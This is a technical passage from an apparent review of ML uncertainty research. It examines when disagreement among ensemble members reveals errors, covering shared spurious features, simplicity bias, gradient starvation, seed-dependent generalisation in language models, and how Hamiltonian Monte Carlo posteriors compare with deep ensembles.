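On ImageNet, a dataset of about a million photographs, the strongest reward for diversity lowered the accuracy of a three-member ensemble from 71.5% to 70.2%. Abe and colleagues attribute this drop to large networks already being correct and confident on most images. When all members are nearly certain of the right answer, they can differ only if at least one becomes less certain or wrong. Indeed, an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward increased diversity.

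Rewarding ensemble members for labelling the training examples differently also pushes them out of the version space, because every function in it gives those examples the same labels. The failure of this reward therefore doesn't show that rewarding disagreement on unlabelled inputs from elsewhere would also fail.

Abe and colleagues also built 1,050 ensembles of networks from a pool of 31 CIFAR-10 architectures. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, mixing architectures helped slightly. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions. Choosing an ensemble by its accuracy therefore tends to select members that agree.

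### Errors that every member makes

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all members make. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures shared mistakes with "average wrong agreement", the share of comparisons between two members in which both give the same wrong label. Unlike disagreement, this measure requires the correct labels.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all the networks in each group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but they often disagreed about individual patients. The share of test images with conflicting predictions ranged from 1.2%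 for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

Lockfisch and colleagues then formed ensembles of two, five or ten networks that answered only when all members agreed. Their answers were correct more often than those of single networks. But for some images, all 50 networks gave the same wrong label, so no ensemble drawn from them could flag the error. The problem was clearest for chest X-rays, where even the ten-member ensembles still agreed on wrong answers.

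These networks shared their pretrained weights and were trained on the data in the same order, so they probably varied less than the networks in a usual deep ensemble. A unanimous error doesn't prove that another function that fits the training data would be right, because the reference label may be wrong or the image may lack the necessary information. The study also doesn't measure how much of the version space the networks cover.

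A larger network did not always reduce the conflicts. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million, predictions became clearly more stable on the two datasets where accuracy also rose by 4.4 percentage points. On the other three, accuracy and stability hardly changed. In Kirsch's experiment on digits, by contrast, disagreement fell without a gain in accuracy, but Kirsch compared probabilities, while Lockfisch and colleagues compared labels.

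Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested disagreement in a world model, a network that a robot can use to predict the results of its actions. In a simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a surface. A frozen image encoder turns each camera frame into features, and three separately trained predictors estimate the features that will follow an action. Khan and Šiljak converted these predictions into block positions and compared them with the simulator's true positions. They then changed the conditions:

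| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar actions, after ten imagined steps | × 2.6 | × 1.2 |
| Friction increased midway, one step ahead | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Floor became slippery midway, one step ahead | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |

In the first row, the predictors worked from their own earlier predictions, as they would when a robot plans. In the other two rows, they received real camera frames. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

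To find the reason, Khan and Šiljak replaced the past frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%, so the predictors hardly used the motion. A separate classifier could often recognise the slippery floor from the same features, so the information was available. But during training, the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so the current frame and the action were almost enough to predict the next frame. The block's motion is therefore a gap in feature coverage that all three members share.

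Khan and Šiljak conclude that more varied starting weights would not help, because the members would still ignore the motion. They have not yet tested members with different image encoders. The experiment used one task and only three members, trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. But the published model also ignored the motion, so short training does not explain that part of the result.

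### Where disagreement does track error

Under familiar conditions, the same world-model ensemble tended to disagree more when its error was larger. For predictions one step ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the block's position was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth predicted step, so disagreement was least informative for the long predictions that planning requires.

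Disagreement can also help to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained a five-member ensemble on records of intensive-care patients. The members' disagreement, measured by mutual information, was on average 2.3 times as high on records of newborns as on those of intensive-care patients. It was higher for a randomly chosen newborn than for a randomly chosen intensive-care patient about 75% of the time. A simpler score based on the confidence of the top prediction ranked the newborn higher 70% of the time.

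*Lost in the Folds* (2026) compared two five-member ensembles for outlining structures in medical images. One ensemble's members differed only in their random seeds, while the other's trained on different subsets of the data. The two were equally accurate, but the ensemble with different seeds detected its own failures better and gave better-calibrated probabilities. The ensemble with different subsets sometimes matched disagreements between human experts more closely. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty. They have consistently done better than approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks, although their advantage narrows when the members are well calibrated.

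Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, for well-calibrated ensembles, two independently trained networks disagree about as often as one of them is wrong. If two networks are each 90% accurate, they should disagree on about 10% of images. At least half of each network's errors would then be on images that the other also gets wrong, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent. The disagreement rate can therefore be a good estimate of the error rate even if it fails to identify many of the individual errors.

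### Why good accuracy and calibration do not establish coverage

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Suppose five networks all tell cows from camels by the background, and the test photographs pair animals with backgrounds in the same way as the training photographs. The ensemble can be perfectly accurate and calibrated on this test, yet all five networks label a cow in a desert "camel". No test photograph shows one animal against the other's usual background, so the results would be the same if some of the networks used the animal instead.

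Adding ambiguous cases to the test may not solve the problem. Young considers a family of tasks in which a hidden switch sets the probability of one label at a new input to either 90% or 10%. The two settings are equally likely, and a task's training data contain no information about which one applies. A network trained across many such tasks learns to output 50%, which is correctly calibrated across the tasks but isn't the right probability in any of them. An ensemble that represented both possibilities would have members at 90% and 10%, with a mutual information of 0.368. In Young's eight-member ensembles, the value was 0.231 after ten training steps but only 0.00035 after 30,000, because every member had learned to output about 50%. This setting differs from a deep ensemble trained on one dataset, but it shows that an ensemble can be well calibrated even when no member represents either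 possibility on its own.

An ensemble can also be good at finding errors without covering the alternatives. The entropy of its average prediction, a common measure of uncertainty, is the sum of the members' average entropy and a mutual information term that measures their disagreement. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, compared total entropy with disagreement alone in simulations of 3 to 50 members, without training any networks. When reviewers could check the 10% of cases with the highest scores, ranking by disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than ranking by total entropy. In these simulations, much of the useful signal came from cases where the members were individually unsure, which a single network could also have flagged.

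## Why do ensemble members learn the same spurious feature?

Khan and Šiljak's three predictors all failed on the slippery floor because none of them used the block's motion, although their inputs contained it. Ensemble members can all ignore the same useful feature whenever another predictive feature is much easier to learn than the rest. Standard training tends to find functions that use the simplest predictive feature, which is called simplicity bias. If that feature is spurious, changing the starting weights and the order of examples may not help, because every run is likely to learn it.

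### Simple and complex features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies this using datasets whose features can be ranked by difficulty. Each input is a list of numbers, usually 50, and each number is a feature that predicts the label. For a linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. For a slab feature, the two classes alternate along the number line. With five slabs, the order might be positive, negative, positive, negative, positive, which takes four cuts to separate.

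Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, a five-slab feature needs four, and a seven-slab feature needs six. The researchers also rotate the data at random, so no single network input corresponds to one feature.

They also made an image version, in which each image stacks a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class the digit is always a zero and the photograph shows a car, and in the other the digit is a one and the photograph shows a truck. The digit and the photograph are therefore completely correlated, like the animals and backgrounds. A standard network trained only on the photographs classified 95.4% correctly, so the photographs are almost sufficient without the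 digits.

### Testing which feature a network uses

Shah and colleagues test a trained network by shuffling one feature across the test examples, as Xin and colleagues did for decision trees. In the joined images, each photograph gets the digit from a randomly chosen image, while the label still matches the vehicle. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depends on the digit. They then shuffle the photographs and make the label match the digit. If the outputs stay the same, the network does not use the vehicle.

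The test can also detect a network that uses both features. Suppose a network gave the digit and the vehicle equal weight. Shuffling the digits would still leave half of the images with a matching digit by chance, and the network would classify these correctly. On the other half it could only guess, so its accuracy would be about 75%.

None of the four standard image networks showed such a mixture. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, shuffling the digits lowered their scores to between 0.50 and 0.52, and shuffling the photographs left them at 1.00. Several types of network gave the same result on the synthetic data. Even when the data had 249 slab features and only one linear feature, the network used only the linear one. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs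 were not too hard to learn.

Changing the optimiser, the type of hidden unit, the penalty on large weights or the scale of the starting weights (by factors from 0.1 to 10) made no difference. In the linear model of cows and camels, however, that scale determined whether the members disagreed.

A more drastic change to the starting weights had some effect. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on seven-slab features alone, then mixed its weights with random ones and trained the mixture on data that also contained a linear feature. The trained network used only the linear feature if random weights made up at least half of the mixture, and otherwise still relied partly on the slabs. Even a network that started with the slab network's exact weights learned to use the linear feature too.

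### Ensembles of networks with the same bias

Shah and colleagues then compared ensembles on two datasets. One had only five-slab features, all equally simple. The other had many seven-slab features and one linear feature with 50% noise, meaning half of the examples received a linear value between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of their label.

| | Only five-slab features | One noisy linear feature, many seven-slab features |
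|---|---|---|
| Single network | about 75% | 75% |
| Ensemble of five | about 90% | 75% |
| Ensemble of ten | about 95% | 75% |

When the features were equally simple, different members relied on different ones, and combining their predictions helped. But every member relied only on the noisy linear feature when it was present, and they all learned essentially the same boundary.

The noise explains the 75% accuracy. A cut at zero correctly classifies all the noise-free examples, which make up half the data, but only half of the noisy ones. An input with a linear value of 0.05, for example, falls on the positive side of every member's cut, whatever its true label. All members therefore misclassify the same quarter of the inputs, so voting cannot correct these errors, and comparing the members' predictions cannot reveal them. A member that used any one of the seven-slab features could have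 classified every input correctly.

In the dataset with equally simple features, single networks scored 75% because Shah and colleagues gave them too few training examples, so they overfitted. Part of the ensemble's gain came from averaging out this overfitting, and the accuracies do not show how much came from the variety of features. The result for the noisy feature does not have this problem, and a related experiment supports it. With only 10% noise, using the linear feature alone gives at most 95% accuracy, and single networks scored 94% to 95% on test data even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

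Variety among equally simple features also helps to detect ambiguity. Even with 50 such features, five members that each use a different one would disagree on about 94% of inputs if the features vary independently after deployment.

### How an easy feature starves the others

Training changes each weight according to how much the change would reduce the loss. For two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, let $y$ be the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and let the margin $m$ be the score multiplied by $y$, which is large when the classifier is confidently right. In a linear classifier, an example in which feature $j$ has the value $x_j$ pushes that feature's weight by an amount proportional to

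$$\frac{y\,x_j}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every feature. The fraction is half of $y\,x_j$ at a margin of 0 and less than 1% of it at a margin of 5. So once one feature has given an example a large margin, that example hardly changes any feature's weight, including weights that have barely started to grow.

In the linear classifier of cows and camels, the animal had the value $\pm 1$ and the background $\pm 2$. If both weights start at zero, the background's weight grows twice as fast. By the time the margin reaches 5, the animal has a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2. A cow on sand then scores $1 - 4 = -3$, and the classifier outputs "camel". Longer training increases both weights but keeps their ratio, so this error remains. If the photographs had no background, the animal's weight would have to reach 5 to produce the same margin. If the background has the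 value $\pm b$, the animal's weight at a margin of 5 is $5/(1+b^2)$, which shrinks as $b$ grows.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which a feature that occurs in every example slows the learning of one that occurs in only some. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the term more broadly: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. It proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when training couples the two. The proof assumes two classes, two interacting features and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights.

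The same paper shows the effect in a network with 500 hidden units and two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large scores did. This supports the explanation, because the penalty limits how far one feature can raise the margin by itself.

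Starvation can help if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that might only add errors.

### A proof for one hidden layer

Gradient starvation describes what happens during training. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, work out the function that training ends in. Their main theorem makes these assumptions, along with some technical ones:

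- Among examples with the same label, the features vary independently.
- One feature, $x_1$, separates the classes with a single cut, and no example lies closer to the cut than a distance $\gamma$, which is at least 1.
- No other feature separates the classes with a single cut, but at least one separates them with several.
- The network has one hidden layer with infinitely many ReLUs, and its starting weights have a scale that lets the hidden layer learn features from the data.
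- Training takes infinitely small steps and converges.

Written out, the function that the theorem gives is

$$f(x) = \frac{[1+\gamma x_1]_+ - [1-\gamma x_1]_+}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}.$$

Under these assumptions, training converges to the function with the largest minimum margin for a given total size of the weights. A network achieves this by using all its weights for the linear feature, so the learned function depends only on $x_1$, however many complex features the data contain.

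The formula does not depend on the random seed either, so every member of an ensemble would learn the same function. But the theorem assumes infinite width, which averages out the random starting weights, as in Dern and colleagues' analysis, so it cannot show how much finite networks vary. Morwani and colleagues also leave open whether the result extends to deeper networks. Shah and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for networks of finite width, but only for one dataset.

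Morwani and colleagues measured the variation between finite networks directly. They trained networks with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 outputs of a frozen image network. Such a network classified photographs from two classes with 93% accuracy, and a single direction in the 2,048-dimensional space almost determined its answer. When they combined one image's position along that direction with everything else from another image, the network still gave the first image's label 90% of the time.

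Morwani and colleagues trained pairs of networks independently on four datasets and found that at least 93% of the more accurate network's mistakes were also made by the other. They then trained further networks after removing the directions that the original network used. These networks still reached high accuracy, and their overlap with the original's mistakes was lower, between 79% and 94%. So other predictive features were available that independent training had not used. The frozen image network probably made the independent pairs more alike than the members of a full deep ensemble would be.

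### Complex features that training does learn

If a simple feature prevents networks from learning other features by removing the loss, networks should still learn a complex feature wherever the simple one leaves errors. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) tested networks in this situation, using images that each joined a digit to a photograph labelled car, cat, dog or truck. One digit appeared with every car and cat, and another with every dog and truck, so the digit narrowed the choice to two labels, but only the photograph could decide between them.

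Du then tested the network on all combinations of digits and photographs. When the digit was the one that had accompanied cars and cats, the network labelled the image "car" or "cat" 99.7% of the time. It labelled 99% of the dogs shown with this digit as cats. Overall, it labelled only 49% of the test images correctly, but it distinguished vehicles from animals correctly in 97% of them. So it used the photographs only to choose between the labels that the digit left open. In another dataset, where the digit alone determined the label, the network ignored the photographs almost entirely.

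The network had also learned less about the photographs than it could have. When Du retrained only its last layer on images without the correlation, accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

These results suggest that a few counterexamples in the training data can make a network learn a second feature, because the first no longer explains every label. A complete correlation leaves no such counterexamples. Du cautions that such a strict hierarchy may be hard to observe outside synthetic data.

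### Language models that differ by seed

Training runs on natural text can differ much more than Shah and colleagues' networks did. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93% of the examples on average.

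In this training data, when the first sentence contains all the words of the second, the second often follows from it, so a model can use this overlap as a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues tested the runs on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Pair of sentences | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
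| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. / The managers heard the secretary. | 0% | 2% | 5% |

On the first two kinds of pair, some runs relied on the shortcut far more than others, so the members of an ensemble would often disagree. Even the best runs on these pairs were far from mastering the grammar, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the last two kinds, the best of 100 runs was right at most 5% of the time, as it was on at least three more of the 15 kinds of pair on which a shortcut fails. An ensemble of all 100 networks would contain no member that handles passive sentences.

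All the runs started from the same pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repeating the pretraining as well would increase the variation, but they did not test this.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that the same networks fall into two groups. They blended the weights of two networks in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The loss stayed low for every blend of networks from the same group but rose in the middle for networks from different groups, so the two groups occupy separate low-loss regions. Networks in the smaller group relied on which words the sentences share, regardless of order. Those in the larger group took account of grammatical structure but tended to assume that any complete phrase or clause within a true sentence is also true. This is also a shortcut, and it fails for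 "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the artist slept.

Juneja and colleagues followed the groups during training on a similar task, judging whether two questions have the same meaning. Networks near the border between the groups sometimes moved to the larger one, but those well inside either group moved deeper into it, so more training would not make all the runs alike. However, much of the variation between runs was in which shortcut they used.

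### Variation among features of similar ease

The experiments are all consistent with the idea that independently trained networks may learn different features when those features are about equally easy to learn, but rarely learn a feature that is much harder than one that already predicts the labels.

However, changing the training data can change how easy a feature is to learn, as Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) showed in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small language models to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, but a model could instead learn to move the first one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit all the training questions.

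The models were also trained to copy statements, and the experiments differed only in which statements they copied. When none of these statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, like the one in the unicorn sentence, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. After 50 failures, the chance that a single run finds the rule could still be as high as about 6%, but even then an ensemble of five would miss it about three times in four. When all the copied statements had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. With a mixture, some runs settled on one rule and some on the other, scoring either 0% or 100% on new questions that distinguish the two, while other runs kept switching between the rules during training. Every run was perfect on questions like those in the training data, so an ordinary test could not tell these cases apart.

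The design of the network matters as well. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could fit the training data by checking only whether a string has equally many opening and closing parentheses, or by also checking whether they are properly nested. The string ")(" has equal counts but is not properly nested. The researchers trained each combination of settings 15 times, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. They then tested the networks on strings with equal counts but improper nesting.

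| Layers | Networks trained | Always followed the counting rule | Followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Only three of the 270 networks followed the nesting rule without exception. With all other settings fixed, changing just the starting weights or the order of the data could alter the share of strings on which a network followed the rule by more than 90 percentage points. The two sources of randomness mattered about equally. But no one-layer network learned the nesting rule with any seed.

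A penalty on large weights pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards the counting rule and two-layer networks towards the nesting rule, so the easier rule depended on the network's design. An ensemble that mixes designs might therefore learn rules that changing only the random seed would miss, although Li, Kaufmann and colleagues did not build such ensembles.

Some of the one-layer networks also show that ensemble members can disagree even when none has learned the harder rule. Of the 30 trained without the weight penalty, 18 accepted all the unfamiliar strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the others. That rule fails on the training data, and these networks did not use it there. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that it is left over from an early stage of training. In an ensemble, one such network and one that counts would disagree on the roughly 55% of test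 strings that begin with a closing parenthesis, and both would wrongly accept the rest. All the one-layer networks trained with the weight penalty counted, so they did not disagree in this way.

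## Does sampling the Bayesian posterior cover more than a deep ensemble?

Every member of a deep ensemble comes from gradient descent, so the ensemble misses whatever gradient descent rarely finds. Bayesian sampling builds an ensemble differently. It starts with a prior over the weights $w$, which usually favours small ones, and uses the training data $D$ to turn it into a posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w).$$

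For a classifier, the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the product of the probabilities the network assigns to the correct labels. A sampler draws networks in proportion to their posterior probability and averages their predictions. With enough samples, every function with appreciable posterior probability should appear, even one that gradient descent never reaches.

The likelihood makes training errors improbable but does not rule them out. Disagreement between two posterior samples therefore doesn't prove that an input is in the region of disagreement, whereas disagreement between two networks that fit the data exactly would. The posterior is closer to a Rashomon set without a sharp limit on the loss.

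### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a network

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape. The height is $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$, so probable networks lie in the valleys. Each round has three steps:

1. Give the ball a random momentum $m$, with one component per weight, each drawn from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps of size $\Delta$. In each one, change the momentum by half a step's worth of slope, move the weights by $\Delta m$, then change the momentum by the other half.
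3. Compare the total energy $E = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{end}}})$. Otherwise keep the old weights and count them again as a sample.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so every move would pass. Finite steps introduce small errors, and the acceptance rule corrects for them.

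The momentum lets the ball travel far before the next sample. Suppose a single weight has a Gaussian posterior centred on zero with standard deviation $\alpha$. Starting from $w_0$ with momentum $m_0$, it swings like a pendulum:

$$w(t) = w_0 \cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, m_0 \sin(t/\alpha).$$

At $t = \pi\alpha/2$, a quarter of a full swing, the first term is zero and the weight equals $\alpha m_0$. This value has exactly the right distribution and is independent of the old weight.

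*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used this travel time for a 20-layer image network. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, one sample takes 70,248 steps, and each step requires the slope of the loss over the whole training set. Samplers that use less compute estimate the slope from small batches and usually skip the acceptance rule, which biases their samples. Full-batch HMC has no such bias if it runs for long enough. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still treats the 2021 HMC study as the gold-standard reference for the posterior.

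HMC requires too much computation for ordinary use. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs and ran three chains, which are separate HMC runs from different starting weights. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, which gave them 720 networks. Each sample took about an hour on 512 TPU chips. The computation equalled more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

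### How closely do ensembles match the posterior?

On ordinary test photographs, HMC was more accurate than the 50-member ensemble. To see how well methods that need less compute approximate the posterior, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues counted how often each method's averaged prediction gave the same label as HMC's. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted photographs | Agreement, corrupted photographs |
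|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Best small-batch sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The deep ensemble came closer to HMC than variational inference did, although people often describe ensembles as non-Bayesian. Variational inference is a standard Bayesian approximation, and in this comparison it fit an independent Gaussian to each weight. The ensemble still predicted a different label from HMC on about a fifth of the corrupted photographs.

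These comparisons concern averages, which can hide disagreement among the members, so they don't measure coverage. There is some direct evidence that the HMC samples vary. For some test images, successive networks from one chain alternated between predicting the true label and a wrong one, each with near certainty.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also checked whether separate chains give different predictions. For each predicted probability, they divided the variance across all chains by the average variance within a chain. A ratio near 1 means one chain varies about as much as several together. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, and for 98% in a second experiment, on film reviews. Some individual weights had much larger ratios, so the chains had not fully mixed in weight space. The researchers acknowledge that no such check can rule out a region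 that all the chains missed, even one that holds most of the posterior probability. The members of an ensemble can likewise all agree and still miss functions that fit the data.

The HMC samples were only slightly better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Their average prediction was less confident on a random house-number photograph than on a random CIFAR-10 photograph 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. A method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs reached 99%.

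### Worse than a single network on corrupted images

HMC's low accuracy on corrupted photographs was surprising because researchers often recommend Bayesian methods for such conditions. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues investigated the cause two months later in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). For the 20-layer network, the gap between HMC and a single trained network was largest on severely pixelated photographs, where HMC scored 44% and the single network 69%. On clean photographs, HMC was more than five points better.

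They repeated the comparison with smaller networks and ten-member deep ensembles. With a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, the ensemble did consistently better than HMC on corrupted digits. On brightened and foggy ones it stayed above 90%, while HMC with one choice of prior did no better than guessing. On photographs of house numbers, HMC was nearly 20 points behind both the ensemble and a single network. A fully connected network gave these results:

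| MNIST test images | Single network | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

In another experiment, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested a spurious feature directly. They altered ten pixels in the training digits to perfectly indicate the label, so those pixels were completely correlated with the digit's shape. The test images lacked this cue.

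| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| HMC | 90.8% | 64.3% |

HMC was two points ahead of the ensemble with one design and almost nine points behind with the other, so sampling the posterior gave no consistent protection. Removing the cue also doesn't show which members relied on it, because a network may use the pixels and the shape together. A test of feature coverage would need images in which the pixels indicate one digit and the shape indicates another.

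### Weights that the data never constrain

In MNIST, some pixels near the border of the image are zero in every training example. A weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight is the same as its prior. Every HMC sample therefore has a random value for this weight, however many digits the training set contains.

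Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the prior variance is 1. If 25 always-dark pixels light up with brightness 1, the score changes by the sum of 25 independent random weights, which has variance 25 and standard deviation 5. A score of 5 normally means about 99% confidence. If an image had that score before the pixels lit up, about one posterior sample in six would now give it a score below zero and therefore the opposite label, though it shows the same object.

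Regularised training instead shrinks the weight until it is close to zero, because the training examples don't affect it and the penalty on large weights reduces it at every step. The lit pixels then have almost no effect on the trained network's output. A deep ensemble averages several such networks, so the pixels have almost no effect on its output either.

The random changes cancel in the average score of a linear model, but not in a network with ReLUs, because a ReLU cuts off negative values. A hidden unit that normally receives an input of 1 outputs 1. If the lit pixels add a random amount with standard deviation 5 to that input, the unit's average output across the posterior rises to about 2.5. The later layers then receive signals unlike any from training.

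Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any weighted sum of pixels that is constant in training, such as the difference between two pixels that always match. For convolutional networks, the condition applies to the small patches that the first layer processes. They tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits along selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least damaged HMC's accuracy but hardly affected a single network's. HMC and the single network were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most.

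By the same explanation, HMC should also do poorly with small training sets, because they leave more directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, HMC scored 53% on ordinary test images and a single network scored 66%. Both scored 90% with 1,000 digits.

Some Bayesian methods that need less compute avoid part of the problem because they approximate the posterior badly. Variational inference with independent Gaussians reproduces the random weight on a single dark pixel, but it generally cannot represent a random combination of several weights. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had already suggested that good results from Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign of a poor approximation.

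### The same randomness can be useful

The noise from dark pixels and the ambiguity in the cow and camel example have the same mathematical form. In the linear version of that example, all weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fit the training data. With independent Gaussian priors of standard deviation $\alpha$, the posterior is centred on $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.4$ and spreads along that line.

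This is exactly the distribution that gradient descent produces from random starting weights with the same $\alpha$ and no weight penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, about 37% of posterior samples classify the cow on sand correctly, the same share as in such an ensemble. HMC would cover no functions in this model that the ensemble misses. But ensembles usually start from small weights or use a weight penalty, and either choice removes most of the spread. In a linear model that also has dark pixels, $\alpha = 1$ would produce both the useful disagreement about the cow and the meaningless disagreement about lit borders.

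Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that reduces the noise. For the first layer's weights, they replace equal variances with the covariance matrix

$$\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ now sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is small. A direction in which the training images vary a lot gets a large prior variance, while one in which they are constant gets only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, lighting the 25 dark pixels would change the score by a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 5.

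With this prior, the convolutional network's accuracy on noisy MNIST digits rose from 33% to 58%. HMC became competitive with deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, though it still did poorly on some corruptions. The prior did not help with the ten spurious pixels. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.0% for the fully connected network and hardly changed for the convolutional one. The researchers explain that the spurious pixels vary a lot in the training data, so the prior allows them large weights.

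In the cow and camel model, the new prior would also remove the useful disagreement. Twice the animal's value minus the background's is zero for every training photograph, so the prior gives that direction a variance of only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, almost every posterior sample would classify the cow on sand as a camel. A border that happened to be black and an animal that happened to match its background look the same in the covariance of the inputs, because both are combinations that never varied in training. Deciding which one deserves alternative hypotheses requires knowledge of the task.

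Another way to reduce the spread is to lower the posterior's temperature, which means raising the posterior to the power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1. This also multiplies the variance of unconstrained weights by $T$. At $T = 0.01$, the standard deviation in the dark-pixel example would fall from 5 to 0.5. In the experiments, low temperatures improved accuracy on noisy images but gave little benefit across the other corruptions. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps one value for each weight and multiplies the hidden units by random noise.

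### Does gradient descent narrow the set?

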